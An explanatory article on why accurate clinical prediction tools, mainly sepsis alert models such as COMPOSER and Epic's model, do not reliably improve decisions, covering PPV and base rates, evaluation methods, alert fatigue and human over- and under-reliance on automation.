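# Acting on accurate predictions: ignored alerts, over-reliance and effective human oversight

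## How a prediction reaches a decision-maker

Prediction tools estimate how likely an event is in a particular case. Hospitals use them to identify patients who may be getting worse, courts to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend, and child-protection agencies to judge which reports of abuse need a visit. Here, a *tool* is any system that outputs a prediction, risk score, alert or recommendation about a case, and the *decision-maker* is the person who receives that output and makes the final decision. Developers usually describe a tool by its accuracy, but accurate predictions don't necessarily improve decisions, because the decision-maker chooses how to act on them.

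Adam Hart, a nurse in Henderson, Nevada, was helping out in his hospital's emergency department when an ambulance brought in an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The hospital's computer system flagged her for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse told Hart to take her vital signs and start intravenous fluids, as the hospital's protocol required. Hart examined her and found a dialysis catheter below her collarbone. He warned that because her kidneys were not working well enough, the routine dose of fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to give it anyway because of the alert. Hart refused, and a physician who had overheard them changed the treatment. The Nevadan's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025) gives much the same account.

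This account comes from Hart, and the hospital would not comment on the case. The account does not establish whether the woman had sepsis. If she did, the prediction was right and the danger came from the treatment that the protocol called for in response.

### From the record to the outcome

Boussina, Shashikumar and colleagues (2024), in *Impact of a deep learning sepsis prediction model on quality of care*, describe each step from a patient's data to the patient's outcome for COMPOSER, a tool that ran in two emergency departments at UC San Diego. Once an hour, the software pulled each patient's vital signs, laboratory results, age, sex, other illnesses and medications from the electronic record. A neural network used these data to score the risk that sepsis would begin within the next four hours. If a patient's data differed too much from the cases in the training set, the software marked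 the case "indeterminate", which prevented some false alarms.

The system sends an *alert* when a score exceeds a threshold that someone has chosen. The San Diego team set theirs to catch 80% of sepsis cases, although on earlier data about four out of five alerts were wrong. The alert appeared when a nurse opened the patient's chart, together with the model's main reasons. The nurse could answer that there was no suspicion of infection, that tests or treatment were already under way, or that the nurse would notify a physician immediately. The first answer silenced the alert for eight hours and the other two for twelve. The nurse could also close the chart without answering. A physician still had to order antibiotics and fluids, and someone had to give them in time to help.

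So at least two people could stop a correct prediction from having any effect. Nurses chose to notify a physician after about 55% of alerts and left 5.9% unanswered. The 5.9% does not include alerts that nurses answered but rejected, for example by clicking "no infection suspected". A commentary on the study, *Integrating artificial intelligence into healthcare systems*, therefore understates dismissals when it treats 5.9% as the share of alerts that nurses dismissed. It credits the low figure partly to the fixed set of answers, which several professions had helped to write.

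In the five months after launch, 9.5% of sepsis patients died in hospital, compared with the 11.4% that the team's statistical model projected for those months without the tool. The study compared results before and after launch, with no control group, and the death rate fell significantly at only one of the two hospitals. This is decent evidence that the whole process from prediction to treatment can work, but weaker evidence about which step reduced deaths.

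### Four results and the measures built on them

A threshold turns each score into either an alert or no alert. An alert is a true alert if the patient develops the condition and a false alert otherwise. If there is no alert, the result is a miss if the patient develops the condition and correct otherwise. The table gives invented numbers for 1,000 patients.

| | Event happens | No event | Total |
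|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 40 (true alerts) | 95 (false alerts) | 135 |
| No alert | 10 (misses) | 855 (correct silence) | 865 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The *base rate* is the share of all cases in which the predicted event happens, here 50 in 1,000, or 5%. *Sensitivity* is the share of events that the tool flags, here 40 of 50, or 80%. *Specificity* is the share of non-events that it leaves unflagged, here 855 of 950, or 90%. *Positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of alerts that are correct, here 40 of 135, or about 30%.

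Researchers also report the *AUC* (area under the curve), which can't be calculated from the table because the table covers only one threshold. The AUC is the chance that the tool scores a randomly chosen patient who develops the condition higher than a randomly chosen patient who does not. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and a value of 1 means that every patient who develops the condition scores higher than every patient who does not.

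These measures matter to different people. A developer comparing two models will look at the AUC. A nurse on the ward gets 135 alerts, finds that 95 are false alarms, and does not directly see the 855 cases in which the tool correctly gave no alert.

### The argument for accuracy

People who build or buy better predictors seldom spell out why better predictions should lead to better results. In full, the reasoning goes like this:

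1. The tool predicts better than the unaided person.
2. Its output arrives in time and in a form that permits action.
3. The person attends to it.
4. The person follows it when it is right and departs from it when it is wrong.
5. The person has the authority, time and means to act.

Therefore, a more accurate tool gives better outcomes.

Work on a tool's accuracy directly addresses the first premise. The others can fail without any change in measured accuracy, and nurses gave Scientific American examples. UC Davis Health spent about a year piloting BioButton, a chest sensor that continuously tracked vital signs, on its bone-marrow transplant unit. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative there, found the alerts too vague to act on. Managers had suggested that the device would help catch strokes early, but Beebe pointed out that changes in heart rate and breathing come late in a stroke,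 after slurred speech or trouble rousing the patient. The hospital decided against the device because its alerts offered no clear advantage over the monitors it already had.

Alerts also take up staff attention. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in Modesto, California, estimates that roughly half the alerts from a central monitoring team are false. Hospital policy requires bedside staff to check every one, which takes them away from patients they already know to be at high risk. That is one nurse's estimate, but checking false alerts takes time from those patients whatever the exact share. Hart had seen the catheter and drawn the right inference from it, but he lacked the authority to change the treatment, which changed only because a physician happened to be within earshot.

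Following a tool selectively is probably the hardest demand for people to meet. Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) summarises an experiment in which 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses rated their concern about a series of patients, with and without a prediction on the screen. Accurate predictions improved their performance by 50 to 60%. When the prediction was most wrong, performance fell by more than 100%, even though the screen also showed vital signs and laboratory results that contradicted it. Participants' ratings moved towards the prediction in both cases.

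Even if all five premises hold, the argument has two gaps. First, it assumes that the action helps, and Hart's patient shows that it doesn't always. Second, the premises describe a tool at one level of accuracy, while the conclusion is about what happens when accuracy rises. The conclusion follows only if people don't get worse at attending to the tool and judging its output as it improves, and older research on automation gives reasons to doubt that.

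### Where the argument comes from

The first premise has the longest record behind it. In 1954 Paul Meehl, a psychologist at the University of Minnesota, reviewed about 20 studies that compared two ways of predicting things such as success at college or on parole. In the clinical method, a professional weighs the facts of a case and forms a judgement. In the statistical method, a formula or table combines the facts in a fixed way. Grove and Meehl (1996), in *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures*, report that the statistical method did as well or better in every one of those early studies. (Meehl had at first scored one for the clinicians, which turned out to rest on a statistical error.)

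Their own later count covers 136 studies. They counted a difference as decisive only if it was at least about as large as the gap between 50% and 60% correct. By that standard, 64 studies favoured the formula, 8 favoured the clinician and 64 found the two about equal. The eight studies that favoured the clinician had nothing obvious in common, and more experienced clinicians did little or no better against the formula.

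The result is striking because the clinicians usually had more information than the formula. In a 1943 study by Sarbin, college counsellors predicted new students' grades after reading their files, seeing their scores on several tests and interviewing them. The equation used only an aptitude score and the high-school record. The counsellors did as well as the equation for women and worse for men. This finding is in tension with the example of Hart's catheter, and with a remark in Scientific American by Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy researcher at Berkeley, that models never have all the data a clinician has, such as how a patient walks or answers questions. Such *contextual information*, meaning facts available to the decision-maker but not to the tool, can settle a single case. Across many cases in Meehl's literature, however, having more of it seldom made people better predictors than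 the formula.

But the count compares two ways of producing a prediction. It does not measure what happens when a person receives the formula's answer and then decides, which is how most hospitals now use these tools. Grove and Meehl criticized clinicians who said they used both methods, calling this a compromise that avoided the practical question of how to combine the facts about a given person. The BioButton pilot also shows that an average over 136 older studies cannot establish that a particular new product outperforms the staff of a particular ward.

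*Ironies of Automation* (1983), by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, describes a central irony in the control of industrial plants. A company installs an automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, then asks the operator to check that it is working. The computer weighs more factors, and faster, than a person can follow, so the operator can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable. If the company brought in the computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator has no sound basis even for that, and Bainbridge called the job "an impossible task".

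Bainbridge also noted that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. Skills fade without practice, so an operator who has spent years monitoring may be a novice again when the system fails. The most reliable systems give operators the least practice, so Bainbridge concluded that these systems may need the largest investment in training.

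If this is right, the first premise works against the fourth, because the better the tool is compared with the person, the less able the person is to catch its mistakes. The argument is strongest when the person and the tool work from the same information. A nurse who can see a catheter that was left out of the calculation can check the output in a way that Bainbridge's operator could not.

The terms *misuse*, *disuse* and *abuse* of automation come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse is relying on automation too much, which leads people to monitor it poorly or make biased decisions. Disuse is neglecting or underusing it. They traced disuse largely to false alarms, which often arise because designers ignore the base rate when they trade false alarms against misses. Abuse is when designers and managers automate a function without considering how it affects the performance of the people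 left working with it. Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, give an example of misuse and one of disuse. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when the navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

### Over-reliance and under-reliance

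Misuse and disuse are broad labels for how people treat a machine, but two narrower terms are more useful for counting errors case by case. *Over-reliance* is accepting the tool's output when it is wrong, and *under-reliance* is rejecting or ignoring the output when it is right. The absence of an alert also counts as output, so a nurse over-relies on the tool if they conclude that a deteriorating patient is fine because there was no alert.

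Under-reliance and over-reliance can occur in the same team. Gor, Sung and colleagues (2026), in *AI, Take the Wheel*, found both in teams of experienced quiz players. The teams settled on an answer, saw suggestions from two AI teammates and then gave a final answer. They failed to take up correct suggestions in 3.9% of opportunities and let wrong ones mislead them in 1.7%.

*Deciding with the machine* (Limongi, 2026) describes two scenes on hospital wards. In one, a nurse on a night shift dismisses a third sepsis alert by reflex after weeks of false ones. In the other, a novice nurse delays reporting a patient's subtle decline because the system has flagged nothing. Limongi gives the scenes to different nurses, but one nurse could make both mistakes in a single shift, dismissing a correct alert and later trusting the system when it has missed a problem.

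A US Navy study comes closest to measuring whether the same people both reject correct alerts and accept false ones. In *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* (Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues, 2025), 36 trained service members searched sonar images of the seabed during about 24 hours without sleep. In three of the four sessions, the software cued each suspected target with a dashed circle, which the operator had to accept or reject. Depending on the session, operators rejected 17 to 22% of the correct cues and accepted 21 to 27% of the false ones. Neither rate changed reliably as they grew more tired. The same 36 people produced both rates within one day, but these are group averages, and individuals varied a good deal in how many correct cues they rejected, so the figures don't prove that every operator made both errors. While still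 alert, operators found 79.4% of the main targets with the cues and 78.7% without them.

*Appropriate reliance* means following the tool when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A general instruction to trust the tool more or less cannot produce this. In the Navy task, an order to accept every circle would have cut under-reliance to zero but raised over-reliance to 100%. To reduce both, the operators needed some way to tell correct circles from incorrect ones, and the circles came with no explanation.

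## What accuracy figures leave out

The argument for accuracy starts from the premise that the tool predicts better than the unaided person. The usual evidence is a validation study, in which researchers run the tool on patients whose data was not used to build it and compare its scores with what later happened. Such a study measures how well the tool predicts, but it can't show that the tool predicts better than the staff unless someone also works out what the staff knew, and when.

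*Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) describes the Epic Sepsis Model as perhaps the most widely implemented machine-learning model in health care. Epic Systems, which sells electronic health records, released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* reports an early outside test, in which researchers there ran the model on close to 40,000 hospitalisations. They found an AUC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Only 12% of the patients the model flagged had sepsis.

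That result is out of date as an assessment of Epic's current product. Epic released a second version in 2022, built with a different statistical method. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) compared the two versions at four US health systems, and the second did better at every site and every threshold. But by Epic's count, more than 100 organisations still used the first version in August 2025, while 95 organisations with 731 hospitals used the second.

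### One model, two counts

Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the second version at the three Tufts Medicine hospitals around Boston. Sepsis occurred in 1,049 (3.3%) of the 31,951 hospitalisations they studied between August and October 2024. The software gave each patient a score from 0 to 100 every 15 minutes, but no clinician saw the scores. The team counted a score of 25 or more as an alert, using the threshold Epic recommends for a first evaluation.

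They first counted by patient, using one score per hospitalisation. For patients who developed sepsis, this was the highest score in the eight hours before onset, and for everyone else it was the highest score of the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, which most people in the field would call excellent. Sensitivity was 62% and specificity 87.6%. The PPV was 14.5%, or about six false alerts for every true one.

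Then they measured accuracy per prediction. Every hour, starting two hours after admission, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis began in the next eight. For the same model and patients, the AUC was now 0.62 and the PPV 4%, or about 24 false alerts for every true one.

Part of the gap comes from repetition. A patient who scores above 25 for a whole day and never develops sepsis is one false alert in the first count and about two dozen in the second. The first count also relies on hindsight, because the researchers knew when each case of sepsis began and looked only at the eight hours before it. This excluded any earlier false alerts for the same patient. Most patients without sepsis also had little time to set off a false alert, since their median stay was 4.7 hours, compared with 6.8 days for patients with sepsis. And 72% of sepsis cases began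 within 12 hours of arrival, so the hourly count includes many later hours with hardly any sepsis to find.

Tuttle and colleagues conclude that counting by patient tends to overstate a model's accuracy. That is probably right for their hospitals, but counting by patient can also understate it. In *The Impact of Evaluation Strategy on Sepsis Prediction Model Performance Metrics*, Do, Rockenschaub and colleagues (2026) applied a different model to 40,132 intensive-care admissions in Berlin. Its AUC was 0.67 when they counted every hourly prediction and about the same when they used each patient's highest score. It was 0.61 for a single prediction made six hours before onset. Patients without sepsis had longer records, which gave them more chances to receive a high score by luck. When the team shortened those records to match those of patients with sepsis, the AUC based on highest scores rose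 by 0.08. An AUC counted by patient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how long the software followed each group.

Other hospitals have had better results than Tufts with the second version. The table gives PPV per patient at settings that catch about 60% of sepsis cases. The figures per prediction are for the next 8 hours at Tufts and Mass General Brigham, and the next 12 hours at the four health systems.

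| Hospitals | AUC per patient | AUC per prediction | PPV per patient | PPV per prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tufts (Tuttle and colleagues) | 0.86 | 0.62 | 14.5% | 4% |
| Four US health systems (Wong and colleagues) | 0.82–0.92 | 0.75–0.85 | 13–26% | 3–5% |
| Mass General Brigham (Dutta and colleagues) | 0.89 | 0.84 | 20% | not given |

The difference in AUC is most likely due to local training. The other hospitals had all fitted the model to their own past patients, while Tufts ran the general version, and Tuttle and colleagues expect that local fitting would have helped. So 0.62 is probably near the low end of what a hospital should expect. False alerts are a more general problem, because even with AUCs of 0.75 to 0.85, staff at the four health systems would have had to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one patient who developed sepsis in the next 12 hours.

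### What muting does

Many hospitals let staff mute repeat alerts, as the San Diego emergency departments did with COMPOSER. When Tuttle and colleagues simulated this by muting the Epic model for eight hours after every alert, its AUC per prediction fell from 0.62 to 0.53, barely better than guessing. By their account, patients who later develop sepsis often set off a false alert early in their stay, and the mute then covers the hours when a correct alert would have come.

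In Berlin, a four-hour mute cut alarms for patients without sepsis from 0.55 an hour to 0.14, and for patients with sepsis from 0.74 to 0.18. Staff would have heard about a quarter as many alarms, with a similar proportion of false ones. Wong and colleagues also found that an eight-hour mute greatly reduced the number of alerts, but PPV remained low. Muting reduces the number of alerts without making the remaining ones more reliable, and it silences some correct ones.

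The Tufts simulation is harsher than practice at San Diego in one respect, because it muted every alert automatically, whereas a San Diego nurse had to respond first. A nurse who has just examined the patient probably misses less while alerts are muted.

### Why most alerts are false

A PPV of 14.5% looks like the mark of a bad model, but most of it comes from the base rate. Take 10,000 patients at the Tufts rate of 3.3%, so that 330 develop sepsis and 9,670 do not. With a sensitivity of 62%, the tool flags about 205 of the 330. With a specificity of 87.6%, it wrongly flags 12.4% of the 9,670, or about 1,199. True alerts make up 205 of 1,404, which is about 15%. The general formula is:

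PPV = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate))

The table repeats the sum with a better tool.

| | True alerts | False alerts | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity 62%, specificity 87.6% | 205 | 1,199 | 15% |
| Sensitivity 62%, specificity 95% | 205 | 484 | 30% |
| Sensitivity 100%, specificity 87.6% | 330 | 1,199 | 22% |

Raising specificity to 95% removes 715 false alerts and doubles the PPV, but seven in ten alerts are still wrong. A tool that caught every case of sepsis without this gain in specificity would have a lower PPV, because the false alerts come from the much larger group of patients who don't have sepsis. At a sensitivity of 62%, specificity would have to reach about 97.9% for half the alerts to be right. A hospital can raise specificity by choosing a higher threshold, but it then misses more cases, and the gain is limited.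 At Mass General Brigham, Dutta and colleagues found no threshold at which more than half of the flagged patients had sepsis.

A hospital can get the wrong PPV if it combines a published sensitivity and specificity with its own base rate, because both measures can vary between groups of patients. In the Tufts data, sepsis was ten times as common in patients over 69 as in those under 34 (7.0% against 0.7%). If sensitivity and specificity had been the same in both groups, PPV would have been much higher in the older group. Instead it was lower, 13.7% against 22.9%, because specificity was only 67.8% in the older group, compared with 99.2% in the younger. This is presumably because many older patients' records show signs of illness for reasons other than sepsis.

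### When an alert is worth acting on

An alert that is usually wrong can still be worth acting on if a miss is much worse than a false alarm. Suppose that a patient has sepsis with probability *p*. If staff act and the patient doesn't have it, they pay the cost of a false alarm, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − *p*) × cost of a false alarm. If they don't act and the patient does have it, they pay the cost of a miss, so the expected cost of waiting is *p* × cost of a miss. Acting is better when waiting would cost more, which rearranges to:

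*p* > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a miss)

The action threshold is the probability above which acting on an alert prevents more harm than it causes. If a miss is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/21, or about 4.8%. A Tufts alert is therefore worth acting on if 14.5% of alerts are correct, but not if only 4% are. At 14.5%, there are about six false alarms for each true alert. If each false alarm does 1 unit of harm, the six do 6 units and the true alert prevents 20, for a net benefit of 14. At 4%, there are 24 false alarms for each true alert, so acting on them all does 4 units more harm than it prevents.

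Which of the two figures applies depends on what the hospital does with an alert. The count by patient is the closer guide if flagged patients go onto a watchlist and get one review each, and Wong and colleagues suggest watchlists for this reason. If staff have to respond each time the score is high, the count by prediction is closer. The same model could therefore be worth having in a hospital that uses a watchlist, but a net burden if that hospital required a response to every high score.

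The ratio of 20 is only an illustration, and real ratios vary a lot. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that estimates whether an ovarian tumour is malignant. Surgeons use the estimate to choose between conservative and more extensive surgery. A common threshold for extensive surgery is 10%, which accepts up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each one that a patient needed. Clinicians from several countries proposed thresholds from 5% (19 unnecessary operations for each needed one) to 40% (three for every two). For the same decision, they differed more than tenfold in how they weighed the two mistakes.

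How bad a false alarm is also depends on the action it prompts. If a miss is 100 times as bad as an unneeded bedside check, the threshold for a check is about 1%, so even an alert with a 4% chance of being right justifies one. The routine dose of fluid was itself dangerous for Hart's dialysis patient, so the threshold for giving it should have been far higher than for examining her. The formula also treats each alert separately, so it doesn't account for how a run of false alerts makes staff less likely to answer the next one.

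The 14.5% figure is an average over everyone the model flagged. The risk is probably well below that for a patient who scores 26 and well above it for one who scores 90. The formula requires each patient's own probability, which Epic's score doesn't provide. Dutta and colleagues note that a score of 60 does not mean a 60% risk. For that, the tool would need good *calibration*, meaning that among patients given a risk of 10%, about 10% go on to have the event.

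The AUC doesn't measure calibration, because it depends only on the order in which the tool ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues note that dividing every probability from the ovarian model by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extremely high risk would then fall below the threshold for cancer surgery. They conclude that no value of the AUC is high enough to make a model "useful". They recommend also reporting *net benefit*, which counts true alerts and subtracts false ones weighted by their harm relative to that of a miss. In the example of 10,000 patients, with each false alert weighted at 1/20, the tool scores 205 − 1,199/20, or about 145. Acting on nobody scores 0, and acting on everybody scores 330 − 9,670/20, or about −154, so the tool is better than either. At Mass General Brigham, the second version of the Epic model gave a net benefit only at low thresholds,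 where a false alert does little harm compared with a miss.

### Warnings that come too late

The second premise is that the output arrives in time to act on. Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, tested this for the first version of the Epic model on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan. In 85% of sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a test for lactate (a marker of poor circulation) before the patient formally met the criteria for sepsis. An alert that comes after such an order adds little to what clinicians already suspect.

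The AUC was 0.87 when the team included every prediction up to discharge, and 0.62 when they excluded predictions made after the patient met the criteria. When they also excluded predictions made after the first of those orders, the AUC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, and sensitivity fell from 79% to 20%. One reason for the drop is that the tool's first version used antibiotics as an input, so its score could rise because a doctor had already started treatment. The last calculation comes closer to testing the first premise than an ordinary validation does, because it covers only the period before the staff had visibly acted.

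The second version does much better here. When Wong and colleagues kept only the predictions made before clinicians first ordered antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUC per patient was still 0.80 to 0.90. For patients the model correctly flagged, the typical alert came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before the first of those orders, depending on the health system. The results at Mass General Brigham were more mixed. Removing predictions made after a blood culture or intravenous antibiotics did not change the AUC under the definition of sepsis used to train the model, but removing those made after the first lactate test lowered it from 0.89 to 0.75.

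How much warning is enough depends on when treatment should start, which may be well before the moment the model predicts. Most of these studies use the Sepsis-3 definition, which combines signs of suspected infection with signs of failing organs. In *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* (2025), Weissman, Hubbard and colleagues gave 153 clinicians written accounts based on eight real cases. On average, the clinicians wanted to start antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition. At Tufts the median warning was two hours. All eight cases were sepsis, which may have made the clinicians readier to treat than they would be on a ward, but a two-hour warning would be late even if the seven-hour gap were half as long.

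The accuracy figures leave out some patients who get no usable warning. The second version is unreliable in the first hour until a blood count comes back, so Wong and colleagues followed Epic's advice and excluded patients who met the sepsis criteria within that hour and had no blood count. This removed 10% to 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the health system. At Michigan, where it removed 30%, a sensitivity of 60% among the remaining cases means detecting about 42% of all sepsis cases.

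### Risk and benefit

Even a timely, well-calibrated warning predicts only what will happen to a patient, but the decision to treat depends on how much treatment would change that. Suppose early treatment lowers one patient's risk of death from 40% to 39% and another's from 10% to 5%. A risk tool ranks the first patient higher, although treatment reduces the second patient's risk by five times as much. The action threshold above also leaves out this difference, because it is calculated as if acting on a true alert prevented all the harm of a miss.

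*Surviving Sepsis Campaign* guidelines set time limits for giving antibiotics. *Mortality and antibiotic timing in deep learning-derived surviving sepsis campaign risk groups* used two models to sort 34,087 patients by their likelihood of having sepsis and of going into shock. About 40% fell into the "possible sepsis" group. Few of them developed sepsis, and the timing of antibiotics made minimal difference to their outcomes. Patients with probable sepsis and a high risk of shock died much more often, but the best timing for them remained unclear. The models could identify patients in danger, but their predictions did not show who needed antibiotics within the hour.

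An AUC cannot show whether acting on a prediction helps patients, or by how much, so researchers have to compare patients whose clinicians received the prediction with patients whose clinicians did not. Taj, Osman and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine*, searched for such comparisons in general adult medicine up to May 2026 and found nine. Care improved fairly consistently, for example through faster antibiotics. Four studies reported fewer deaths, but three of them were not randomised. One of the randomised trials covered 598 emergency patients with sepsis. When an alert went to staff and a pharmacist, patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0 and spent 24.1 of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital, compared with 22.5. That is a worthwhile gain if it holds up elsewhere.

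### Outcomes that nobody looked for

All of these figures depend on knowing which patients had sepsis. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection only if a clinician took a culture and gave antibiotics. Wong and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis therefore leaves out any sepsis that nobody treated. This is the problem of *selective labels*, in which the outcome is recorded only for cases that someone chose to investigate.

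Cases that clinicians miss distort the count. If the tool flags a patient whose sepsis no one suspects, the study records a false alert, even though an alert is most valuable for such a patient. If the tool does not flag the patient, the study records a correct result. A tool whose alerts match the clinicians' diagnoses will therefore look accurate even where the clinicians are wrong. The first version of the Epic model had this problem built in, because Epic had defined the onset of sepsis as the moment a clinician intervened. Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, told the University of Michigan that "clinicians miss sepsis" and that the model had in effect learned to predict the sepsis they recognised.

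The choice of sepsis definition alone can change the results substantially. Dutta and colleagues scored the same predictions against three standard definitions. Depending on the definition, the share of patients with sepsis ranged from 1.2% to 2.9%, and the AUC ranged from 0.85 to 0.94.

Once a tool is in use, its alerts can also affect the labels. An alert may prompt a doctor to take a culture and start antibiotics, which helps the patient meet the definition of sepsis, so the alert counts as correct. Wong and colleagues considered this possibility and found that sepsis rates stayed in line with earlier years at all four health systems, so the effect there was probably small. Such an effect is harder to rule out when the decision removes the outcome altogether. If a judge detains a defendant because of a high risk score, no one finds out whether that person would have reoffended if released.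 The tool's accuracy can then be measured only on the defendants judges released, and judges may have released them for reasons that were not recorded.

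## Ignored alerts and unused tools

The third premise in the argument for accuracy is that the decision-maker attends to the tool's output. Researchers usually test this by counting *overrides*, which are decisions that depart from the tool's recommendation. A doctor usually overrides a prescribing alert by closing the warning and ordering the drug anyway. In *Appropriateness of Overridden Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry*, Poly, Islam and colleagues (2020) reviewed 23 studies of such alerts and found override rates from 46% to 96%. The usual explanation is *alert fatigue*, in which people respond less to alerts because they get so many or because the alerts are often false. But an override rate combines several kinds of behaviour, and some of them are reasonable.

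### Four ways to ignore a tool

A decision-maker may fail to notice an alert, dismiss it unread, read it and reject it, or stop using the tool altogether. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026), in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia about how they handle alerts. Some overlooked alerts, mostly icons and flags that did not interrupt them. Many recognised a pop-up from its title or layout and closed it on sight, which one doctor compared to "whack-a-mole". Others read the alert and worked out whether it applied to the patient. This last group found alerts the most tiring, while doctors who closed them on sight often did not feel fatigued.

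Some staff stop using the tool. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (2026) covers 48 studies of alerts from wearable monitors, 30 of which found mainly negative effects. In some of the hospitals, staff had disabled or avoided the alarms because of earlier experience with them. Low use is common for decision-support software in general. Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of clinicians' acceptance and use of clinical decision support*, cite an average uptake of 34.2% across 60 groups in earlier studies.

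A computer log isn't enough to tell these behaviours apart. It records the same click whether or not the doctor read the alert, and it records no overrides for a tool that nobody opens. The difference matters because better accuracy can only persuade people who still read the output. A doctor who closes every sepsis alert without reading it, for example, won't notice that the hospital has installed a better model.

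### Why people stop responding

The *cry-wolf effect* occurs when people respond less to an alarm because it has often been false. At Tufts, only about 4% of the Epic sepsis model's hourly alerts would have been right. If each alert had the same independent chance of being right, a nurse who answered 20 alerts would have had a 44% chance of finding no real cases.

People may also respond to alerts about as often as the alerts are right, which psychologists call *probability matching*. In the invented example of 1,000 patients, 40 of 135 alerts were right, or about 30%. If nurses answered 30% of the alerts but couldn't tell which were true, they would answer about 12 of the 40 true ones. The tool would still have a sensitivity of 80%, but its alerts would lead nurses to only about 12 of the 50 patients who needed them, or 24%.

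Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tested two explanations for alert fatigue. Clinicians may be overloaded with too much information to pick out what matters, or they may become desensitised to alerts as they get used to them. The team studied 112 clinicians at family health centres in and around New York between 2010 and 2013, who received about 1.27 million reminders, for example about vaccines and diabetes tests, and 326,000 drug alerts. The median clinician accepted 19% of reminders and none of the drug alerts.

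The results fit overload better. The acceptance rate fell by 30% with each additional reminder per visit, for example from 20% to 14%. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient that year. About a quarter of reminders were repeats. Clinicians overrode 88% of repeats if they had overridden the reminder the first time, compared with 52% if they had accepted it. This could be habit, but the reminder may also still have been irrelevant for the same reason as before.

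If desensitisation were the cause, clinicians should have accepted new reminders often at first and less often later. Only one of the six new reminders in the study followed that pattern. It was for flu vaccination in people over 65, many of whom had probably been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. But six reminders is a small sample, and Ancker and colleagues cite another study in which the response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

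The study compared clinicians with one another, so those who received many reminders may have differed in other ways. Ancker and colleagues also cite a hospital that retired irrelevant drug alerts, after which pharmacists' override rate fell from 93% to 86%. This drop may not show that alert volume causes overrides, because removing alerts that everyone overrides lowers the rate even if pharmacists treat the remaining ones no differently.

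Clinicians with more patients or visits per year were no less likely to accept alerts. But a yearly total doesn't show how rushed someone was when an alert appeared, and the doctors whom Newton and colleagues interviewed said they were quicker to dismiss alerts when pressed for time, such as on ward rounds, when covering several wards at night, and at the end of a shift. Alerts that appeared when they opened a patient's chart interrupted the task they had opened it for. One doctor said an interruption might make them forget two of the six pieces of information they were holding in mind. Some also gave the alerts low priority because they assumed that automated messages were less urgent.

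A sepsis alert at Penn State's teaching hospital combined several of these problems. It appeared every time a doctor opened the chart of an adult who met its criteria. Doctors could silence it for a while by recording why the patient did not need treatment, but nothing on the screen indicated this. *Evaluation of sepsis CDS tool knowledge and utilization among graduate medical trainees* (Hijjawi and Ssentongo, 2026) reports a 2022 survey of the hospital's trainee doctors. Of the 80 who knew the alert, 45% did not know how to silence it and 62.5% complained of excessive alerts. Sixty-seven of the 80 found the alert or its linked treatment guide unhelpful and answered questions about why. Three-quarters of these 67 said that the alert flagged patients who clearly did not have sepsis, and 69% said that it flagged patients already receiving treatment. Almost nine in ten supported a plan to switch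 it off temporarily. Only 92 of 673 trainees answered the survey, and those annoyed by the alert were probably more likely to reply, so the percentages may be too high for trainees as a whole.

### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

Specialists in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, distinguish two ways of depending on an alarm. *Compliance* means acting when the alarm sounds. *Reliance*, in this narrower sense, means carrying on with other work while it is silent, assuming nothing is wrong. False alarms mainly reduce compliance, because people who respond find no problem, while misses mainly reduce reliance, because people who trusted the silence later discover a problem.

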